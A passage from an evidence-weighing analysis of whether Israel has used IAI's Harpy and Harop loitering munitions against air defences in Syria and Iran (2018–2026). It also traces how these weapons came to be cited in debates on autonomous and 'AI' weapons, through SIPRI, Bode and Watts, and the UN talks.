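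The use of other weapons against Iran's air defences is better documented. Iran International's *Drones helped locate Iran missile launchers during June war, Israeli firm says* (2025) reports a statement by Elbit Systems, which makes the Hermes 900 drone, that the drone had helped to strike air defences and radars. Elbit has an interest in making such claims, but wreckage shows that armed Hermes 900s flew over Iran. OSMP has a picture of a Mikholit, a small guided bomb, from the weapons pod of one that came down there. Larger Heron TP drones also took part. CTech's *We brought Gaza to Iran* reports that the air force used drones to attack about 500 targets, many of them connected with Iran's missiles.

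Iranian media also displayed launchers for remotely operated Spike missiles, which Israeli agents had reportedly hidden in Iran for use against air defences. The launchers are another reason to interpret the Zanjan debris cautiously, because several kinds of Israeli guided weapon were in use inside Iran at the same time, some in unfamiliar versions.

The Zanjan entry is still the best evidence that Israel has used Harop. It concerns parts of the weapon itself, and specialists in identifying munitions labelled them. The evidence would be much stronger if they had noted which part they recognised.

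### The war of 2026

Israel and the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Loitering munitions were common on both sides, according to a commentary from RUSI, a London defence research institute. That makes Israeli use of Harop plausible, but the accounts discussed below contain no report of a strike with either Harop or Harpy. Coverage of such a recent war is incomplete, so Israel may have used them without it being reported in these accounts.

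The Jerusalem Post came closest to reporting that Israel used the Harop, in a survey of Israeli drones during the war. It wrote that loitering systems "such as the SkyStriker and Harop would add" to the operation, which describes what they could do without saying that Israel used them. The article does say that the Hermes 900 helped to strike mobile air defences in June 2025.

The most detailed study of drone use against Iranian air defences in this war, FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026), covers American drones. It examined more than 35 videos from US Central Command and found that drones helped destroy at least three radars, along with anti-aircraft guns, missile launchers and electronic warfare systems. Most of the footage probably came from long-endurance drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry missiles or mark a target with a laser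 for another aircraft. FPRI mentions Harop only in connection with Azerbaijan's 2020 campaign, but a study based on American videos was unlikely to find an Israeli Harop strike.

Reports about Israel's own attacks on air defences place more emphasis on air-launched missiles. The Spectator Australia credited Rafael's Rocks missile with winning Israel control of the air over Tehran early in the war. Rocks can find its target by matching images of the scene or by using anti-radiation technology, and the aircrew can redirect or abort it in flight. It can therefore perform some of the functions of both Harpy and Harop, and it reaches its target much faster.

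Israel struck Iran again on 8 June 2026. Iran said the weapons were air-launched ballistic missiles, according to Ynetnews' *Iran alleges Israel used air-launched ballistic missiles in overnight attack* (2026). *ЦАХАЛ применил против Ирана ракеты, о которых предпочитал помалкивать* (2026), from the Russian-language Israeli site IsraelInfo, lists air defences among the targets and, citing foreign sources, names the missiles as Rocks and Rampage. It does not mention Harop.

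The next day IAI and the American company Palladyne AI announced a plan to make and sell Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy in the United States. IAI called its loitering munitions "combat-proven". The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop* named Azerbaijan and India as recent battlefield users, but not Israel. A sales announcement would have been a good place to mention Israeli combat use, but Israeli secrecy could explain the omission just as well as a lack of use.

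### Why Harpy may be missing from the record

Outside observers tried to identify the weapons used in the strikes of May 2018, January 2019 and December 2024 partly from footage that the IDF released. The original Harpy has no camera, so it could not record anything like the Damascus clips. A nearby drone or aircraft might film the radar exploding, but the footage would not necessarily show what hit it.

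Evidence on the ground is also hard to obtain. Harpy's targets usually stand inside military sites, whose owners have little reason to publish pictures of a destroyed radar. Satellite images can show the damage but rarely show what caused it. T-Intelligence, for example, reported that Israel destroyed a Chinese-made JY-27 early warning radar near Damascus airport in January 2019, but did not say which weapon was used. Harpy also destroys itself if it finds no radar, which leaves less to recover.

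The strikes that observers have tried to match to a particular weapon are therefore a biased sample. Weapons with cameras, such as Delilah, Spike NLOS and Harop, are much more likely to appear in it than Harpy, whatever Israel uses. Heavy use of Harpy over many years might still have left some trace, because drones crash or fail to explode, and their engines and wings survive. The lack of any such find is mild evidence against frequent use, but little evidence against a few attacks on closed military sites.

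The table rates the evidence that Israel used Harop in each case, which is separate from the evidence that a strike took place.

| Date and place | Target | Named Harop | Evidence for Harop |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018, Mezzeh airfield, Damascus | Pantsir-S1 | Sputnik, T-Intelligence | Weak: the film shows a camera-guided weapon, and Delilah is likelier |
| January 2019, near Damascus airport | Pantsir and another launcher | T-Intelligence, The National Interest | Weak, but better than 2018: soldiers reported slow munitions and winged debris |
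| December 2024, Latakia and Minet el-Beida | Ships in port, after strikes on air defence batteries | Marineschepen.nl | Weak: other specialists suggested Spike NLOS or Green Dragon |
| June 2025, Zanjan Province, Iran | Unknown | OSMP | Moderate: photographed debris, but no published reasoning |
| February to June 2026, Iran | Air defences and other targets | No report found | None found |

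## How the reports entered the debate on autonomous weapons

Harpy was a common example in arguments about autonomous weapons years before anyone named Harop as the weapon in the Pantsir film. Those arguments are about whether armed forces should use weapons that can attack autonomously, as Harpy already could. In January 2019 The Economist suggested that Israel's Harops might have chosen their own targets in Syria, but there is very little evidence for this.

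### Harpy and Harop as examples before 2018

In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns, then its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to suspend some work on "lethal autonomous robotics". He defined these as robotic weapons that choose and attack targets on their own once someone has activated them. He listed Harpy among systems already in use with "various degrees of autonomy and lethality", and called it an autonomous weapon for finding and destroying radars. He cited a website about Israeli weapons for this. The list also included the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching American warships, and Taranis, a British prototype drone that needed permission to attack.

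In the same paragraph, Heyns wrote that no robot with full lethal autonomy had yet been deployed. That is hard to reconcile with his own definition, which Harpy seems to meet. He may have been relying on his earlier distinction between automatic machines, which work in predictable surroundings, and autonomous ones, which can cope with open and changing surroundings. Harpy falls between the two, since it flies over a battlefield but only compares radio signals with a stored list.

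A 2014 commentary for Just Security, an online forum on law and security, pointed out that the technology behind Harpy was decades old and not especially sophisticated. It asked why, if states wanted simple autonomous weapons for uncluttered places, they had not already used them.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found 154 systems that used autonomy for at least part of the targeting process. In 50 of these, the software helps a person who decides whether to fire. Another 31 also help an operator, but Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish whether they can fire by themselves. A further 24 are surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed. The remaining 49 can attack a target without an operator's direct involvement.

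The survey's appendix lists 49 systems: 19 air defence systems, 17 systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets and missiles, three sentry guns, nine loitering weapons and Taranis. At least nine of these were cancelled or unfinished projects, so The Economist was wrong to describe all 49 as "deployed". The list also includes the Pantsir-S1, so by this measure the vehicle at Mezzeh could attack autonomously, just as Harop supposedly could.

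Most of the 49 systems are defensive, and their crews use the automatic mode when an incoming missile leaves too little time for a person to react. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of that could find and attack targets on their own. They counted four operational models, all Israeli: Harpy, its successor Harpy NG, Harop, and Orbiter 1K, made by the company Aeronautics.

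Boulanin and Verbruggen described two modes for Harop. In the autonomous mode, which they thought was probably reserved for attacks on air defences, it would search for radar signals and behave much like an anti-radiation missile. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, an operator would supervise the attack through the munition's camera and could call it off until a few seconds before impact.

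The SIPRI survey cites articles on defence websites for the two modes, including the Defense Update page on Harpy. Two months before the survey came out, IAI had described Harop as camera-guided with a man in the loop. SIPRI marks entries with an asterisk where its information conflicts, but the Harop entry has none. The survey gave the dual-seeker description a reputable source but added little evidence for it.

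### The Economist's claim about Syria

The Economist's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* (2019) begins with a Harop leaving its launcher and circling unsupervised until it detects a radar. The article says that operators can also steer the weapon by camera and that Azerbaijan probably did so in 2016, but that the Harops Israel used against air defences in Syria "may have been free to do their own thing". It gives no source for this and names no particular strike.

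The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, posted the article's opening paragraphs on its website and credited them to Scharre and Horowitz. But the full article quotes the two as outside experts, and neither quotation concerns Syria. Because both are well-known specialists in autonomous weapons, a reader of the CNAS page could easily take the claim about Syria as their expert judgement.

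CNAS dates the article to 17 January 2019. So does RUSI's *Autonomous Weapons and the New Laws Of War* (2019), a short notice about a RUSI researcher whom the magazine had quoted. The strikes near Damascus airport that T-Intelligence attributed to Harop began on 20 January, so the claim cannot be based on them.

That leaves the Pantsir strike of May 2018 as the most likely source, because Sputnik and Al-Masdar News had already named the Harop as the weapon. The match is imperfect, since The Economist wrote about several Harops and several air defence systems, while the public claims concerned one of each. The Economist may have generalised from a single case or had information that never became public.

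At least one other detail in the passage is unreliable. The Economist listed Germany among the countries that had bought Harop. According to Watts and Bode, Germany signed a contract in 2009 and tested the weapon together with a German surveillance drone, but decided not to buy Harop.

### What would have to be true

The claim holds for the strike at Mezzeh only if the weapon was a Harop with an anti-radiation seeker, its crew used the mode that relies on that seeker, and the Pantsir's radar was transmitting.

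The evidence that the weapon was a Harop is weak, and it was more likely a Delilah. IAI lists only cameras as the Harop's sensors, and no public document shows that Israel had a version with a radar seeker.

No public evidence shows that Israel used an autonomous mode that night. The film fits operator control a little better, because an operator needs a picture to choose a target and call off the attack. But a Harop with both kinds of seeker could follow a radar signal while its camera filmed the dive, and a ground station could record the film without anyone intervening.

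The last seconds of an operator-controlled attack might look much the same, because Harop's software tracks the chosen target during the dive. The IDF's ten-second clip begins too late to show the search. Film of the search would be more useful, especially if it showed how the weapon came to aim at this vehicle and whether anyone had to approve the attack.

A weapon could also attack autonomously by recognising a vehicle in its camera picture. IAI's 2025 brochure says that Harop itself locates and identifies targets, which might include doing so by image recognition. The Economist's claim, however, was about what it called the weapon's "radar-sniffing mode", and no source says that Israel used image recognition to attack autonomously at Mezzeh.

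It is also unknown whether the Pantsir's radar was transmitting, and its crew may have been standing outside.

Suppose there was an even chance that the weapon was a Harop, an even chance that such a Harop had a radar seeker, and an even chance that the crew used the seeker. The chance of all three would be one in eight. This figure doesn't need to be reduced further to account for whether the radar was on, since a weapon that homed on the Pantsir must have had a signal to follow for at least part of its flight. These numbers are illustrative, but an even chance is generous for both the weapon and the seeker.

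Operator control is the better assumption because all three weapons that observers have proposed for this strike are usually used that way, but none of this proves that a person chose the target.

Later reports provide little support for The Economist's claim. The Pantsir in the January 2019 film appeared to have its radar off, and the published description of the debris from Zanjan in June 2025 does not show how the weapon found its target.

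### Does an operator solve the problem?

A Harop may raise some of the same concerns even when an operator controls it. Bode and Watts (2023) argue this in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, using a sample of 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states have acquired. They drew on public sources, including manufacturers' brochures and press reports, and wrote case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. None of the case studies concerns Israel's own operations.

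Bode and Watts distinguish Harpy from most other loitering munitions because its sensor can trigger an attack. Manufacturers generally advertise the others as requiring an operator to authorise each strike, watch through a data link and abort if conditions change. Because a person authorises the force, Bode and Watts do not think these weapons fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons. They caution that it is unclear whether any armed force has used systems like Harpy in an autonomous mode.

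Bode and Watts mainly argue that an operator's approval can become a formality. If software finds a target and presents it for approval, the operator may know little about it beyond what the system displays. Mobile weapons that can search a large area for a long time also make it harder to predict when, where and against whom someone will use force. Bode and Watts fear that each new weapon makes this weaker kind of control seem more normal, without governments openly agreeing to it.

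Watts and Bode list a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours for Harpy. A commander might have good reason to believe at launch that there are no civilians near the radars in the patrol area, but civilians could arrive during the flight, and the weapon would not detect them. At Mezzeh, by contrast, the camera showed three people beside the truck. An operator who saw them could at least consider who they were, although a few seconds of video would leave little time.

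The case is more persuasive as a warning about design than as a measure of what happens in combat. Bode and Watts acknowledge that public sources do not reveal the precise quality of human control over these weapons. Brochures cannot show how often operators reject a target the software has suggested, how long they take to decide, or what other intelligence they have. Bode and Watts therefore ask governments to publish more about control and operator training.

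The survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen, published six years earlier, provides the basis for a reply. People decide in advance where a loitering weapon may attack, how long it may search and what category of target it may strike. Target recognition software generally searches for large, distinctive military objects, such as tanks, aircraft, submarines and radars. In the operator-controlled mode, a person can also abort the attack until just before impact.

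This is a serious reply, especially for military radars, which are much easier to distinguish from civilian objects than people are. But the two safeguards it relies on mostly belong to different weapons. The restriction to radars applies to Harpy, which needs no operator's approval to attack. The abort function that lets a person call off an attack belongs to Harop, which can also attack vehicles and many other targets. Harpy's abort function responds only to a radar shutting down, not to a civilian nearby.

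Boulanin and Verbruggen consider neither safeguard sufficient in every case. They point out that existing systems cannot tell whether civilians surround a target. As an example of human supervision failing, they cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking warplane, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency.

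Bode and Watts want a binding treaty that would limit how long and over what area such weapons can operate. It would also ban their use against people, keep fully autonomous versions out of populated areas, and allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature. A Harpy attack on an isolated missile battery could probably meet these rules if the operator restricted the Harpy's patrol area and flight time. The same weapon might break them if it spent nine hours searching for radars near a city.

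### Israel and the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate. When Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote their survey, 19 states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted to ban such weapons before they spread. Most other states said they were not ready to discuss a ban. Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended loitering weapons as a practical test case, in which delegates could ask which places, search times and forms of control would make their use unacceptable.

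Israel has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It has argued in international talks that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons and that autonomy could sometimes help armed forces comply with that law. In December 2023, Israel abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4.

A state may oppose a ban to protect its exports, keep future options open or avoid revealing how its forces operate, so Israel's opposition is not an admission that it has used autonomous weapons. Its secrecy makes the proposed test case harder to carry out, because delegates would need to know, among other things, Israel's rules for using Harpy and Harop.

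The convention's expert group has a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it should be binding. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so Israel or any other member can block an agreement there.

### From autonomous weapons to "AI" weapons

Descriptions of Harpy and Harop have also changed because writers increasingly treat autonomy and artificial intelligence as the same thing. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* gives "the Israeli Harop/Harpy" as an example of "AI-driven autonomy" and refers readers to Boulanin and Verbruggen. This description merges two weapons with different seekers and goes beyond their survey, which described target recognition as matching signals or shapes to stored patterns and found machine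 learning in weapons only in experimental research. An undated commentary by TRENDS Research & Advisory calls Harop "a fully autonomous loitering munition".

In its coverage of the June 2026 partnership between IAI and Palladyne AI, The Jerusalem Post described both Harpy and Harop as designed for "autonomous search and engagement". It did not mention the distinction IAI had drawn between them in 2017.

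The AI in Palladyne AI's deal with IAI is mostly a plan. In Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026), Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, said the company intended to add new AI software that would let the drones work as a swarm. Palladyne wanted to enter them in a US Army competition for long-range precision munitions that autumn. The announcement is therefore not evidence that the weapons Israel used, or may have used, in 2018 had AI.

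*Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions*, an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, blurs that difference by describing all three weapons as AI-enabled and able to identify and engage targets independently. It classifies the deal as an AI hazard, meaning that the deal could plausibly lead to harm but has not been linked to any. The text is labelled "AI generated", and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns readers not to present it as its official view. The entry is poor evidence of how the weapons work, though it is useful evidence of how people and software now label them.

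Bode and Watts were more cautious about the term "AI". They found references to AI for only two of the 24 loitering munitions they studied, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Harpy's radar matching might count as AI under a very broad definition, but it doesn't need the machine learning that most readers would associate with the term.

The planned swarming software could make the label more accurate and the concerns about control more urgent. If several Harops shared information and divided targets among themselves, one operator might have to supervise many attacks at once. Boulanin and Verbruggen asked in 2017 what human control would mean in a large swarm. It is unclear from Palladyne's public descriptions whether its software would only coordinate the drones' flight or also help choose their targets.
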